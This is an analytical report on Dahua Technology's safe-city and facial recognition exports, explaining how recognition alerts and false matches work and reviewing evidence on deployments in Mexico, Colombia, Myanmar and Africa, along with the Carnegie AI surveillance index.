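# Dahua Technology's safe-city exports and the global spread of AI surveillance

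## What Dahua sells to cities and how it reaches foreign buyers

Dahua Technology, a Chinese company based in Hangzhou, makes surveillance cameras and the recorders, servers and software that go with them. It does business in more than 180 countries. Its customers include city and national governments that buy "safe city" systems, which combine street cameras, recognition software and a police control room. A safe city is the policing part of a "smart city", which uses sensors and data to run services such as traffic, water and waste collection. Supporters expect these systems to reduce crime and road deaths. Critics fear digital authoritarianism, a government's use of digital technology to watch, control or repress its population, and ask whether Chinese companies spread it by selling the equipment.

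### The company

Fu Liquan and four others founded Dahua (大华股份) in 2001. The summary of its latest annual report, *2025 年年度报告摘要* (大华股份, 2026), dates the company's entry into foreign markets to 2003 and its first local offices abroad to 2014. Dahua now counts 75 subsidiaries and branches outside China. Its shares have traded in Shenzhen since 2008, and Fu is the largest shareholder. *Dahua's Links to Human Rights Abuses in East Turkistan* (Setiwaldi, 2023), a briefing for the advocacy group Uyghur Human Rights Project, put Fu's holding at just over 33 percent in the third quarter of 2022 and identified Fu as secretary of the company's Communist Party committee. The state-owned operator China Mobile held 8.8 percent, and two state-owned securities firms held another 1.6 percent. Dahua is therefore a private company with a minority state stake, and it says its state-owned investors have no operational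 control.

Dahua claims on its website to rank second in the world market. Hikvision, also based in Hangzhou, ranks first and is nearly three times as large. Hikvision (2026) reported revenue of 92.5 billion yuan for 2025, while Quartr's *Zhejiang Dahua Technology Co. (002236) Q4 2025 earnings summary* (2026) gives 32.7 billion yuan (about US$4.6 billion) for Dahua. Estimates of their combined share of the camera market range from "over one third" in 2021 (Setiwaldi) to about 40 percent in 2024. Shares calculated from the companies' total revenue are too high because both also sell door locks, robots and car electronics.

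In a guide for government buyers, Dahua (2025) puts foreign revenue at more than half of its 2024 total, which means over 16 billion of 32.2 billion yuan. Dahua's *2026 Third Quarter Report* (2026) shows total revenue of 25.1 billion yuan for the first nine months of 2026, up 9.6 percent from a year earlier. According to the brokers' research in 中财网's *大华股份Q3营收增8.7% AI创新提速 智能化升级驱动长期价值* (2026), the government business and dollar sales in South and Southeast Asia were both growing at double-digit rates. Foreign revenue is a poor measure of safe-city exports because it also includes cameras for shops, factories and homes.

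### From a face to an alert

Suppose a woman walks through a bus station in a city that has bought such a system. A camera above the gate films her at about 25 frames a second. A small neural network, often inside the camera, searches each frame for a face, follows it from frame to frame and saves the sharpest cropped image of it. At this stage the software has located her face but has not identified her. Bad light or a steep angle degrades every later step, which is one reason Dahua sells cameras designed for night and backlit scenes.

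A server, or a more powerful camera, then rotates and scales the crop so the eyes are at fixed points, and passes it through a larger network. The network produces a template, which is a list of typically a few hundred numbers. Engineers train the network on photographs of many people until the lists are close together for pictures of the same person and far apart for pictures of different people.

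The police keep a watchlist of templates made the same way from photographs of people they want to find. The software compares each new face with every entry and computes a similarity score for each comparison. It raises an alert if the highest score reaches a threshold set by the operator. Lowering the threshold catches more wanted people but also flags more strangers. A longer list also increases the chance of flagging a stranger. If a stranger has a chance *f* of matching any single entry by accident, and the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one accidental match against *N* entries is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*, or roughly *N* × *f* while that product is small. If *f* is one in ten million and the list has 10,000 entries, about one stranger in a thousand sets off an alert.

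The alert goes to the command centre, where police bring video, alerts and databases together. Dahua's press release *Together for a Sustainable Future* (2025) describes a "city operation center" that joins cameras, radars, traffic signals and alarms on one platform. An officer sees the new picture beside the stored one, with the place and time, and decides whether to dismiss the match or send a patrol. The technology doesn't force anyone to make this check, so whether it happens depends on local rules and on how many alerts the officer has to get through.

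Most passers-by match nothing, but the system can keep their pictures and templates too, for as long as the buyer chooses and storage allows. Police can later upload a photograph and search for where that face has appeared over the past month. Dahua's guide for governments lists "one person one file" and "travel route" among its city-security functions, along with "7 types high-risk person" and a scoring model. The list shows how a tool for finding a few wanted people can also record where everyone else has been, but it isn't evidence that a given buyer has turned these functions on.

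Number plates are simpler to match. A camera photographs the vehicle, software reads the plate as text, and a database searches for that text on a watchlist, such as a list of stolen cars. Plates are designed to be read and each should be unique, so the comparison needs no similarity score. Errors still occur when the software misreads a character or a thief copies a plate. Stored readings from many cameras can be used to reconstruct a car's journeys. Text takes up so little space that the archive can be enormous. Dahua describes a database for one Brazilian highway with room for 2 billion entries.

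### How many alerts are right

The numbers in this example are invented. A city's cameras scan 1,000,000 faces a day, and 100 of them belong to wanted people. The system finds 90 percent of the wanted people and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else. Police therefore receive 90 correct alerts and about 1,000 false ones (0.1 percent of the other 999,900 faces) each day. Roughly one alert in twelve is correct, and an alert arrives about every 80 seconds.

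A seller could truthfully call this system 99.9 percent accurate, since it handles 99.9 percent of faces correctly. Most of its alerts are still false because wanted people are so rare in the crowd. If only 10 of them passed the cameras instead of 100, fewer than one alert in a hundred would be right. With 100 wanted people, a higher threshold that cut the false-alert rate to 0.01 percent and the share of wanted people found to 80 percent would produce 80 true alerts and about 100 false ones, but it would miss ten more wanted people. Real errors also cluster, since a commuter who resembles someone on the list may set off the same alert every morning.

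### An ordinary camera and AI surveillance

An ordinary camera records video for a person to watch. In AI surveillance, software recognises faces, vehicles or behaviour, or flags suspects. Dahua sells equipment for both, so a Dahua camera on a lamp post does not prove that anyone is running facial recognition on its footage.

It is also easy to assume wrongly that a camera network has no recognition software. The software can run in the camera, in the recorder or on a distant server, so a city can add it years after installing the cameras. In a district of Hangzhou, for example, Dahua says it connected 30,000 public video sources to one platform and ran nearly 30 algorithms on them, for purposes such as forest-fire prevention and pollution control. An inventory of cameras would have looked much the same before and after. Classifying a foreign project therefore requires knowing which software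 the buyer licensed and which functions it uses, and photographs and shipping records rarely show this.

### What the 2025 and 2026 products add

Older systems could search only for what engineers had prepared in advance, such as a face, a plate or the colour of a coat. In 2023 Dahua released a family of large AI models called Xinghan, which it has since built into cameras, recorders and servers. An officer can now type a description, such as "man in a red jacket carrying a ladder", and get the matching clips. Models of this kind convert pictures and sentences into lists of numbers that can be compared directly, and the search returns the pictures whose numbers are closest to those of the phrase. Dahua also offers "text-defined alarms", which report each new match to a written description.

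The models also classify behaviour. The 大华股份 annual report describes alerts for 12 complex behaviours, including fighting, carrying a weapon and holding up a banner. The banner alert has an obvious use against protesters. The report describes it as part of the company's models for public security, not as part of any foreign sale. However, the English-language guide presents alarms that users define in text to foreign governments, and a buyer could presumably use that function to write its own banner alert.

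Dahua claims that the behaviour models are at least 20 percent more accurate than its smaller ones, and that warnings traffic police define in words, such as a pickup truck with people riding in the back, are right more than 95 percent of the time. Dahua also says it has compressed the models enough to run on modest chips inside cameras, which would let a city use them without a large data centre. Brokers' research in 中财网's *大华股份AI业务高增115% 调价落地盈利将修复* (2026) puts revenue from large-model products at 1.64 billion yuan for the first nine months of 2026, up 115 percent. That is about 6.5 percent of the company's revenue.

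### Routes to a foreign government

The simplest route is a direct tender. A ministry or city publishes its requirements, Dahua or its local subsidiary bids, and the company's name appears on the contract.

Many sales go through a reseller, a local firm that sells or installs the equipment. Dahua says its foreign strategy is to deepen its sales channels and win over system integrators, the firms that combine equipment from several makers into one installation. Setiwaldi counts more than 2,100 sales partners worldwide. When a city buys through a reseller, it signs with the local firm, and Dahua's name may appear only in an equipment list at the back of the bid, if the city publishes the bid.

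Some companies put their own brands on equipment made by Dahua, as Intelbras does in Brazil. Even the United States government had trouble recognizing Dahua equipment sold under other names. Setiwaldi reports that federal agencies, including the military, bought surveillance equipment from Lorex, a brand that Dahua wholly owned at the time.

Finally, Dahua cameras can arrive as part of another company's project. A telecoms company or construction group wins the contract for a whole safe city, perhaps with a soft loan tied to equipment from the lender's country, and buys the cameras from whichever supplier suits it. This is easy because Dahua's products support ONVIF, an industry protocol that lets one maker's cameras work with another maker's software. A control room may therefore run a rival's recognition software on Dahua's pictures, or Dahua's software on a rival's, so the system can't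 always be attributed to a single company.

Public records show which firm signed a contract, but that firm's own purchases from suppliers are private. Researchers therefore need other ways to identify the manufacturer, and each has limits. Freedom-of-information requests work only where the law provides for them. The British group Big Brother Watch used them to establish that more than 70 percent of UK councils had Hikvision or Dahua cameras by July 2022. Internet scans work in any country, but they detect only equipment that is visible online. The review site Top10VPN found 1.5 million Dahua camera networks outside China in October 2021, but such scans don't show who uses the cameras or whether they have facial recognition. Dahua's own case studies describe what it installed but often don't name the customer, referring instead to "a major city in Turkey" or "one of the airports in the Philippines".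 Dahua's absence from a country's procurement records is therefore weak evidence that its equipment is not used there.

### The record in China

Dahua's work in Xinjiang, the region in western China where most Uyghurs live, is part of the export debate partly because the company's product had the same name there. In 2017 Dahua took on "Safe City" and "Safe County" projects in the region, including a ten-year contract in Yarkand worth 4.3 billion yuan. IPVM, a research firm that covers the video surveillance industry, later found Dahua documents from 2019 and 2020 that referred to "real-time Uyghur warnings", alerts to police when software classified a face as Uyghur. In November 2020 it also found code for tracking Uyghurs in a Dahua software kit, which the company removed after IPVM pointed it out. In 2018 the US Congress barred federal agencies from buying Dahua equipment. In October 2019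 the Commerce Department, citing the repression in Xinjiang, put the company on its Entity List, which restricts exports of American goods to listed firms. In November 2022 the Federal Communications Commission in effect closed the US market to new Dahua models. Dahua sold its US subsidiary in 2024, and in December of that year Reuters reported that the company had left Xinjiang. None of these measures stops a third country from buying Dahua equipment. Dahua "flatly rejects" the charge of complicity in human rights abuses, calls its technology neutral and says it has never developed products aimed at an ethnic group. That denial is hard to reconcile with the documents and the code, and Dahua has itself defended the sale of "skin color" analytics as a basic feature of a security system. However, the evidence on the Uyghur alerts concerns police in China, and Setiwaldi documents no sale of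 the alerts to a foreign government.

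## Where Dahua's systems have been installed, region by region

Outside China, the best evidence of a police facial recognition system using Dahua's software comes from the Mexican state of Coahuila. There is less evidence for other Latin American cities, and the evidence for Myanmar comes largely from three anonymous insiders. Researchers who studied 11 African countries found heavy spending on surveillance and signs of misuse, but published accounts of their work name other Chinese companies as the suppliers.

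### Coahuila

In January 2019 the governor of Coahuila, Miguel Riquelme, was negotiating a five-year, US$30 million contract with Dahua, according to Biometric Update's *Mexican state of Coahuila to deploy 1,100 cameras with facial recognition*. The Mexican state, which borders Texas, wanted 1,100 cameras with software to recognise faces and vehicles. Riquelme expected installation to take six to nine months after both sides signed.

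On 2 April Riquelme presented a "Video Intelligence System for Security". *No nos vean la cara* (Pietrasanta, Macías and Narváez, 2025), a study for the Mexican digital rights group R3D, describes about 1,300 cameras at 370 sites in the state's eleven most populous cities. A third of the cameras can recognise faces and number plates. The state estimated the cost, including the modernisation of several command centres, at 600 million pesos, a little over US$30 million at the time, so the system closely matches the one under negotiation with Dahua in January. Ventas de Seguridad's *State of Coahuila adheres 1,300 more cameras to its video surveillance system* instead places all 1,300 in Torreón and Saltillo. It cites Riquelme as saying that installation was 95 percent complete while the police were still recruiting operators.

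Dahua told the press that the algorithms it provided had been "tropicalized" to identify the "Mexican phenotype", according to Al Sur, a consortium of Latin American digital rights groups. Biometric Update, which quotes Al Sur's report, dates the deployment to 2021. So Dahua supplied recognition software and probably cameras as well. The state has withheld the purchase documents, which would show whether Dahua was the main contractor.

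"Tropicalizing" presumably meant further training on faces like those the cameras would see, which could reduce errors. Pietrasanta and colleagues identify the shortage of Indigenous and darker-skinned faces in training data as one cause of errors, and they cite a US federal study in which software misidentified Black and Asian people 10 to 100 times as often as white people. Al Sur infers that Dahua had access to data on Mexicans. That is plausible, but the company could also have bought or collected suitable photographs elsewhere, and it did not say in its statement where they came from.

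The state wanted the system to match faces against Plataforma México, the national criminal database, and the records of the electoral institute, which issues voters' photo identity cards. Luis Campos, who directed the state's command-centre platform under Riquelme, later told an interviewer that the system lacked the computing power to search databases of that size in real time. Faster computers would not have prevented false matches. Mexico had around 90 million registered voters at the time, so even a one-in-ten-million chance of error per entry would produce about nine false matches for every face searched. Police could still use the software to check faces against a short watchlist, or to search recordings for one face after a crime. The state has not disclosed the similarity threshold it uses, so outsiders cannot estimate how many alerts are false.

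It is also unclear why the cameras were put where they are. In response to a freedom-of-information request, the state security ministry told R3D that it had chosen the places with the most crime. But Pietrasanta and colleagues cite an investigation by the Mexican outlet Quinto Elemento Lab that found no relation between the cameras' locations and crime rates. Only one of the regions that received facial recognition cameras had seen crime increase since 2018. This last comparison is weaker evidence, since a region can have a lot of crime without an increase, but the lack of any relation to crime rates contradicts the ministry.

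Access to the system extends beyond the state police. The army, the National Guard, municipal police and state prosecutors all help run the command centre for La Laguna, the region around Torreón. In May 2019 Riquelme sent the state congress a bill to regulate the technology, which listed emotion detection among the system's capabilities. By May 2025 congress had debated neither that bill nor a second one from 2021. Riquelme's successor, Manolo Jiménez Salinas, announced in December 2023 that the state would add facial and number-plate recognition at checkpoints on the highways into Coahuila. Pietrasanta and colleagues argue that so much secrecy makes abuse hard to detect, a serious concern in Mexico, where investigators have documented the use of other surveillance tools against journalists and activists.

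### Other projects in Latin America

Ibagué, the capital of the Colombian department of Tolima, started using a Dahua video system in April 2023. *Video surveillance with AI strengthens the security of Ibagué* (2023), in the trade magazine Ventas de Seguridad, reported that the authorities would be able to run facial recognition on any of the cameras. If so, the software probably runs on a central server, though cameras high on poles would capture few usable faces. The article is evidence that Ibagué bought the capability, but showing that the city used it would require evidence of a watchlist, a search or an arrest.

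In San Francisco de Campeche, in south-eastern Mexico, Dahua installed a "smart" traffic-light system. It replaced old lights that constantly broke down and caused jams at the city's main junctions. In a promotional article, SecurityInformed calls the project the first of its kind in Latin America and credits it with less congestion and safer roads. Replacing faulty lights could plausibly have had these effects, but the claims come from the seller. Campeche is one of Dahua's smart-city projects, but nothing in the article indicates that it involves facial recognition.

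The main source for Argentina, Brazil and Ecuador is a 2021 investigation by the international digital rights group Access Now and partners in the three countries. Its summary, *Surveillance Tech in Latin America*, lists Dahua among nine suppliers of biometric surveillance technology to the region, alongside Hikvision, Huawei, Israel's AnyVision, Japan's NEC and France's IDEMIA. It does not match companies to cities. The investigators found that politicians responded to high crime rates with technology, and that most of the press repeated their claims without asking whether the technology worked. Companies sometimes gave equipment away to enter the market or win political favour. Cameras supplied free can be installed without the public tender that would have recorded the supplier.

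States in Brazil's Northeast and Southeast have promoted facial recognition heavily as a security measure without offering evidence of its benefits, according to the Portuguese edition of Access Now (2021). Its use has also spread in Argentina. *Surveillance Technology in Argentina*, a follow-up by Access Now's Argentine partner, the Association for Civil Rights (ADC), added the province of Salta to the list of places with facial recognition. These findings describe the market in which Dahua competes, but they do not show that it supplied any particular state's or province's system.

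Dahua equipment also reaches Brazil through Intelbras, a Brazilian company that sells it under its own brand. Access Now's *Remote biometric surveillance in Latin America* quotes Intelbras's 2022 reply that it had "no connection or responsibility for the actions of the Chinese company", although Dahua then owned 10 percent of Intelbras and had a representative on its board. The shareholding and board seat contradict the denial of any connection. The denial of responsibility is more defensible, since a company does not direct the conduct of its minority shareholder, though Intelbras is responsible for its own sales. A city's contract with Intelbras is a reason to look for Dahua hardware, but confirming that Dahua made a given camera requires the model number.

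### Myanmar

Myanmar's army seized power on 1 February 2021 and has used deadly force against protesters. In July 2022 the junta was installing cameras capable of facial recognition in more cities, according to Reuters' *Myanmar's junta rolls out Chinese camera surveillance systems in more cities* (2022). The report relied on three people who had worked on the projects or still did. They said the tenders described safe cities meant to maintain security and, in some cases, to preserve "civil peace". Under a military government, that phrase could easily cover the suppression of protest.

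More than 200 Dahua cameras were due to go up in Mawlamyine, Myanmar's fourth-largest city. Biometric Update's *Myanmar expands facial recognition-ready surveillance ‘safe cities’*, which draws on the Reuters report, reports five new city projects in addition to those already built or under way. Four of the earlier projects predate the coup, so the junta took over and extended a programme that Aung San Suu Kyi's elected government had begun.

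Reuters' three sources said local procurement firms, including Fisca Security & Communication and Naung Yoe Technologies, won the tenders and obtained cameras and some related technology from Dahua, Huawei and Hikvision. Dahua did not respond to Reuters' request for comment. Hikvision replied that it had never sold directly to Myanmar's authorities, that its overseas customers were distributors and integrators, and that it had sold no facial recognition technology into the country. Its denial of direct sales does not rule out its cameras reaching the junta through resellers. Hikvision did not say whether it knew of hardware capable of running facial recognition software reaching Myanmar.

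The country's best-known facial recognition system uses Huawei cameras rather than Dahua's. Human Rights Watch (2021) reported that the authorities in the capital, Naypyidaw, switched on 335 Huawei cameras in eight townships in December 2020, before the coup. One of Reuters' sources confirmed that the city combined Huawei cameras with facial recognition software. Reuters also describes a Hikvision traffic command centre in Yangon, connected to a mix of camera brands, and at least 300 Huawei cameras in Mandalay. Dahua's documented role is therefore the Mawlamyine order and an unspecified share of the equipment that local firms bought for other cities.

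DW, the German broadcaster, later wrote that the cameras from all three companies automatically scan faces and plates and alert the authorities to people on a wanted list. Reuters' sources had said only that the cameras were capable of this. Activists had good reason to be afraid in either case. Thinzar Shunlei Yi, an activist in Yangon, told DW that the opposition was "now resisting a digital authoritarian regime", and DW reported plans for cameras in cities across all 14 states and divisions. Reuters established that suitable Dahua cameras were supplied to a government that was killing protesters, but not that an alert from one of them led to an arrest. Myanmar is an extreme case and a poor guide to Dahua's business in the rest of Asia.

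### The 2026 study of eleven African countries

*Smart City Surveillance in Africa*, published in March 2026 by the UK's Institute of Development Studies, examines country by country the systems that monitor public space through facial or number-plate recognition in Algeria, Egypt, Kenya, Mauritius, Mozambique, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal, Uganda, Zambia and Zimbabwe. What it calls smart-city surveillance is mostly safe-city systems. Its editors are Tony Roberts, a digital rights researcher, and Wairagala Wakabi, who directs the Uganda-based policy group CIPESA. Its contributors belong to the African Digital Rights Network, a group of 50 activists, analysts and academics from 20 countries.

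The researchers found at least US$2 billion of spending. IPS's *Rapid Rise of Smart City Surveillance Tech Across Africa* (2026), which carries the institute's announcement, lists more than US$470 million for Nigeria, US$456 million for Mauritius and US$219 million for Kenya, together more than half of the total. Mauritius, with about 1.3 million inhabitants, spent roughly US$360 per person, while Nigeria spent about US$2. The total is a minimum because the researchers had no figures for two of the eleven countries and only incomplete public accounts for the other nine, and governments often keep surveillance spending secret.

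Nyabiage's *Chinese surveillance tech rolled out in Africa* reports that Chinese companies supplied equipment to every country in the study. Firms from South Korea, Israel and the United States also sell in the region, but the Chinese companies offer a complete package of cameras, software, training and maintenance, and Chinese banks lend the money. Semafor's *Africa’s rising spending on Chinese surveillance tech* (2026) gives the researchers' example of such a soft loan. China Eximbank, a state bank, might lend US$250 million on condition that the government buys Hikvision cameras and a command centre that Huawei or ZTE builds and services. The government gets a system it could not have paid for at once, but it gives up the chance to seek a cheaper supplier and depends on the original vendors for repairs and upgrades long after installation.

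Rest of World's *Africa pours $2 billion into controversial Chinese surveillance tech* (2026) quotes Wakabi and Roberts, who wrote that the loans "are conditional on the purchase of Chinese technology and services". The article describes the lenders as private banks, but Wakabi calls them state-linked, which fits China Eximbank better.

#### Use against critics

Wakabi made the strongest accusations in a CIVICUS interview, *African Governments are Using “Smart City” Systems to Monitor Dissent*. Wakabi said the authorities in Uganda and Zimbabwe use AI surveillance, including facial recognition, to identify and monitor activists, opposition leaders and protesters, even after a protest has ended. On Zimbabwe, the institute's announcement reports only that government critics fear such targeting. Rest of World also cites reports that police used facial recognition to monitor activists in Uganda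 and the youth-led protests in Kenya.

In Mozambique, researchers found smart cameras in places where the political opposition is concentrated. This is suspicious, but opposition parties in many countries are strongest in cities, where a police force worried about crime would also put its cameras. A comparison with equally busy districts that favour the ruling party would help show whether the cameras were placed to watch the opposition or to fight crime. Surveillance can deter people even where the software performs badly, and Wakabi reports that activists and journalists stay away from protests because they expect the police to identify them later.

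Almost none of the countries studied has a dedicated law on public cameras, facial recognition or AI, and none gives citizens an adequate remedy for errors or abuse, according to Biometric Update's *Smart City projects in 11 African countries reveal major digital authoritarianism risks*. The study recommends laws that define permitted uses, require a judge's approval for some kinds of monitoring and limit how long technology providers may keep data. Its funder, the Open Society Foundation, supports human rights work, and several contributors campaign on these issues, which is a reason to check its accusations case by case. This hardly affects the spending figures that come from governments' own accounts.

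#### Crime

Governments justified the purchases as a defence against crime and terrorism, but the researchers found "no compelling evidence" that the systems had reduced either in any of the eleven countries. To show that cameras reduce crime, a city would need to compare figures from before and after installation on similar streets with and without cameras, and check whether offenders had moved elsewhere. Where nobody has made that comparison, the cameras may still have prevented some crimes. Even so, the burden of proof lies with the buyer of a system that records everyone, and these governments spent at least US$2 billion without being able to show a benefit.

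Senegal and Zambia bought the systems even though the official justification fits them poorly. The institute's announcement describes both countries as having no terrorist threat or serious crime problem, while Wakabi told CIVICUS more cautiously that their terrorism threats were relatively low.

#### Dahua's place in the African findings

Semafor and Biometric Update name Hikvision, Huawei and ZTE as suppliers when they describe the study. Neither mentions Dahua, and Wakabi did not mention it to CIVICUS. In earlier work on Ghana, which is not one of the eleven countries, the Institute of Development Studies identified Huawei's facial recognition software behind the cameras in Accra and the regional capitals. Summaries tend to name the largest contractors, so Dahua may still have supplied cameras for some of these projects, perhaps as a subcontractor. But this evidence does not show that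 any of the US$2 billion went to Dahua, or that the misuse in Uganda or Zimbabwe involved its products.

### How the regions compare

| Place | Dahua's documented role | Recognition functions | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coahuila, Mexico | Negotiated the contract and provided algorithms | Installed on about a third of 1,300 cameras; extent of use unclear | The governor, Dahua's statement to the press, R3D's research |
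| Ibagué, Colombia | Supplied the video system | Advertised for every camera | Trade press |
| Campeche, Mexico | Supplied traffic lights | Traffic management | Promotional article |
| Brazil | Owned 10 percent of Intelbras in 2022 | Vary by product and buyer | Access Now |
| Mawlamyine, Myanmar | More than 200 cameras on order in 2022, in a programme that buys through local firms | Cameras described as capable; use not established | Reuters' three sources |
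| Eleven African countries | None in the published accounts | Reportedly used against critics in Uganda and Zimbabwe | Institute of Development Studies |

The evidence is strongest for Coahuila, because a governor answerable for public money and a company selling its software had opposite reasons to be careful, yet both openly described Dahua's involvement. Reuters' sources on Myanmar had direct knowledge but were unnamed, and they described orders in progress, so the number of cameras finally installed in Mawlamyine may differ. The trade press reports sales to promote them, so there is little reason to doubt that Dahua made the sales in Ibagué and Campeche, but the coverage is a poor guide to how well the systems work or whom the police watch with them. The research on Africa contains the most detailed allegations of political misuse, but it ties them much more securely to governments and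 Chinese lending than to Dahua.

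## What the Carnegie index counted and where Dahua appears in it

Steven Feldstein, a former US State Department official, created the AI Global Surveillance (AIGS) Index to find out how far AI surveillance has spread and which companies supply most of it. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank, published the index in 2019 with his paper *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance*. The paper's summary names Dahua among the four main Chinese suppliers, but the country table in its appendix lists Dahua in only six places.

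### How Feldstein built it

Feldstein searched for public evidence on each of 176 states, a standard list that omits those with fewer than 250,000 people. His sources included news articles, company documents, academic papers and reports by campaign groups, mostly from 2017 to 2019. He ranked them in three tiers of reliability, with major international papers such as the *New York Times* in the first, large national media in the second, and blogs and other web articles in the third. He used third-tier sources only when several sources agreed.

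For each country, he checked whether the documents showed that the government used AI surveillance. If they did, he recorded one or more of three types: safe city, facial recognition and smart policing (software that analyses large amounts of data to guide police work or predict crime). He left out cloud computing and automated passport gates, which he classed as supporting technologies.

A country needed only one documented system to get a tick, so a country with a pilot in a single city counts the same as China. Feldstein did this deliberately, because he thought the evidence was too thin to score the extent of surveillance without adding his own bias. He also did not try to separate lawful use from abuse. A country's absence means only that he found too little evidence. He left out Angola, Belarus, Hungary and five others because his evidence on them was circumstantial. The project had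 one full-time researcher and some volunteers, so it could not check installations on the ground.

### The main results

Feldstein found AI surveillance in at least 75 countries, or 43 percent of those assessed. Of these, 64 had facial recognition, 56 had safe cities and 52 had smart policing (the paper elsewhere gives 53). Chinese companies supplied 63 countries and American companies 32. Huawei alone supplied 50, compared with 14 for Japan's NEC and 11 for IBM. The Chinese totals match the appendix only if China is counted, so the export figures should be 62 countries for all Chinese companies and 49 for Huawei.

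Many readers were surprised that Feldstein found AI surveillance in 51 percent of liberal democracies but only 37 percent of closed autocracies, with the types of government in between at 41 percent. The appendix lists 20 liberal democracies and 10 closed autocracies with AI surveillance, which implies totals of about 39 and 27 countries, so four more closed autocracies with a documented system would have erased the gap. Evidence is also easier to find where the press is free and governments publish their contracts. The figures therefore don't show that democracies watch their citizens more closely than dictatorships do. Feldstein concluded that the type of government is a poor guide to who buys the technology, but that the quality of a country's institutions largely determines whether the technology is abused.

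He thought military spending was a better predictor, since 40 of the 50 biggest spenders had AI surveillance. But big spenders tend to be large or rich countries with many cities, and AI surveillance in any one city could be enough for the index to count the country.

### The argument about China

Feldstein called China "a major driver" of AI surveillance. He reported that Chinese companies often combine their sales pitches with soft loans. This, he wrote, matters most in countries such as Kenya, Laos, Mongolia, Uganda and Uzbekistan, which might not otherwise get the technology. In Mauritius, long-term Chinese government financing required the use of Chinese firms, and the Mauritian government turned to Huawei for its safe city. Feldstein asked how far Beijing was subsidising repressive technology in this way. The index has no column for loans, so his argument about them rests on individual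 cases rather than the count.

He was more doubtful that Beijing was directing companies to export its model of government. He saw some truth in the idea, since Zimbabwe and Venezuela bought Chinese systems that they could hardly have obtained elsewhere. But he found that Chinese companies sold to liberal democracies as much as to authoritarian states. The appendix supports this finding, listing a Chinese supplier in 14 of the 20 liberal democracies with AI surveillance and in 8 of the 9 closed autocracies other than China. Repressive governments also rarely relied on suppliers from one country. Saudi Arabia, for example, bought from China's Huawei, Britain's BAE and Japan's NEC.

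In Thailand, an interior ministry official told Feldstein that China had not offered any AI and that "Thais have to ask". One interview in one country is weak evidence about Chinese policy, and Feldstein left open whether the companies were pursuing profit or following state orders. Most of his evidence of state ties, such as subsidies and a former chairwoman's past work for the Ministry of State Security, concerns Huawei and is of little use for judging Dahua.

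### Dahua's six entries

| Country | Type of government in the index | Other companies listed |
|---|---|---|
| Argentina | Electoral democracy | Axis, Bosch, Huawei, NEC, ZTE |
| Bahrain | Closed autocracy | None |
| Brazil | Electoral democracy | Axis, IBM |
| Mexico | Electoral democracy | Cisco, Infinova, Telmex, Thales |
| Mongolia | Electoral democracy | SenseTime |
| Turkey | Electoral autocracy | Avigilon, Havelsan, Infinova |

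The index lists Dahua in six of 75 countries, or 8 percent. Hikvision appears in 15 and ZTE in 8. NEC, IBM and the American software company Palantir also appear in more countries than Dahua. Dahua's place among the four leading Chinese suppliers makes sense given its size, but it doesn't follow from the index's country count.

Feldstein classes four of the six countries as electoral democracies. He applies the label generously, including to Morocco and Singapore, but it fits Dahua's customers fairly well. The research project Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), whose ratings he used in a later essay, also classed Brazil, Mexico and Mongolia as electoral democracies in 2021. This evidence suggests that Dahua's documented government customers were mostly imperfect democracies, but six cases are too few to describe the company's whole export business.

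The appendix doesn't list what Dahua supplied or to which city, and it doesn't show whether Dahua's own software did the recognition. The Mexican entry fits the Coahuila project of the same year. The index lists Hikvision and Huawei as the suppliers for Myanmar. Three years later, Reuters reported the order of Dahua cameras for Mawlamyine.

None of the six is in Africa. The 2019 index included nine of the eleven African countries in the Institute of Development Studies' 2026 study (all but Mozambique and Senegal), and it lists Huawei in all nine. Both projects therefore indicate that Dahua was not a prominent supplier there, but both may have missed companies that supply cameras to a main contractor.

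### Does the Belt and Road Initiative matter?

Feldstein reported "considerable overlap" between AI surveillance and the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of overseas infrastructure finance. He based this on a count of 36 member countries, which he defined in two ways. In the summary, 36 is the number of members with Chinese AI surveillance technology, while in the main text it is the number of the 86 members with significant AI surveillance technology from any supplier. The choice of definition makes a large difference when members are compared with the 90 countries outside the initiative.

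| What the 36 members have | Share of the 86 members | Share of the 90 other countries |
|---|---|---|
| AI surveillance from any supplier | 42 percent (36) | 43 percent (39) |
| Chinese AI surveillance technology | 42 percent (36) | 30 percent (27) |

If the figure of 36 counts members with AI surveillance of any origin, members are about as likely as other countries to adopt it. If it counts only members with Chinese technology, members are noticeably more likely than other countries to buy from China.

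The ticks in the appendix support the summary's version. They imply that about 40 members had AI surveillance from some supplier, so 36 is more plausibly the number with Chinese equipment. If 40 members had it, adoption would be about 47 percent among members and 39 percent among other countries, a modest difference.

Even the wider gap for Chinese technology doesn't show that the initiative caused the sales. Countries that already traded heavily with China may have been more willing both to join and to buy Chinese cameras, and poorer countries have reason to want cheap equipment whether or not they are members. A better test would compare the date each country joined with the dates of its contracts, but the index doesn't record either.

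### IPVM's objections and Feldstein's replies

The most detailed criticism came from IPVM, the video surveillance research firm that later found Dahua's Uyghur-tracking code. In *Critiquing Carnegie's AI Surveillance Paper*, IPVM praised the project's aim but argued that Feldstein had misjudged both what counts as AI surveillance and who sells it.

IPVM's most damaging finding was that some of the index's evidence concerned ordinary cameras. Feldstein had cited case studies by the Swedish camera maker Axis from China and South Korea in 2009, and from Argentina in 2013, in which Axis supplied only basic cameras. In Argentina, another company provided the number-plate recognition. He had also named Pelco as a key company in the United States based on a press release about a partnership and a market report that only mentioned it. Feldstein accepted that the Axis material did not belong and said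 he had corrected the index, but the paper's appendix still lists Axis in four countries, including Argentina and Brazil. Removing Axis would not affect Dahua's entries in those countries, but the mistake is a reason to check the evidence for the Dahua entries.

IPVM also questioned the sources for Canada. One described sensors that detect leaks in water pipes in the city of Markham, and another covered facial recognition in private shopping malls. Feldstein replied that he had classified the Markham project as a smart city without surveillance and had not counted it. He agreed that the malls should not be in the index and removed them.

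IPVM also thought the index *understated* the spread of the technology. Hikvision had made AI a standard part of its range and was selling it in virtually every country, and dozens of smaller Chinese firms offered cheap facial recognition cameras. Feldstein answered that he was interested in government use at scale, and that a few cameras bought by a police department reveal much less than a thousand connected to a control room. This is a good reason not to count everything on sale, but the paper sets no minimum size, so a reader can't tell how large a system had to be to count.

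The "key companies" column drew sharper criticism. For China it omitted Megvii, a large Chinese facial recognition company, yet included Axis, whose business there was negligible. For the United States it omitted BriefCam, which IPVM called by far the most common AI service among American police. SenseTime, then the world's most valuable AI start-up, was listed only for Mongolia. Feldstein replied that he did not want to leave companies out altogether but wanted to be accurate about who had supplied what. IPVM sympathised, and admitted that even its own specialists would struggle to name the key companies in more than 70 countries.

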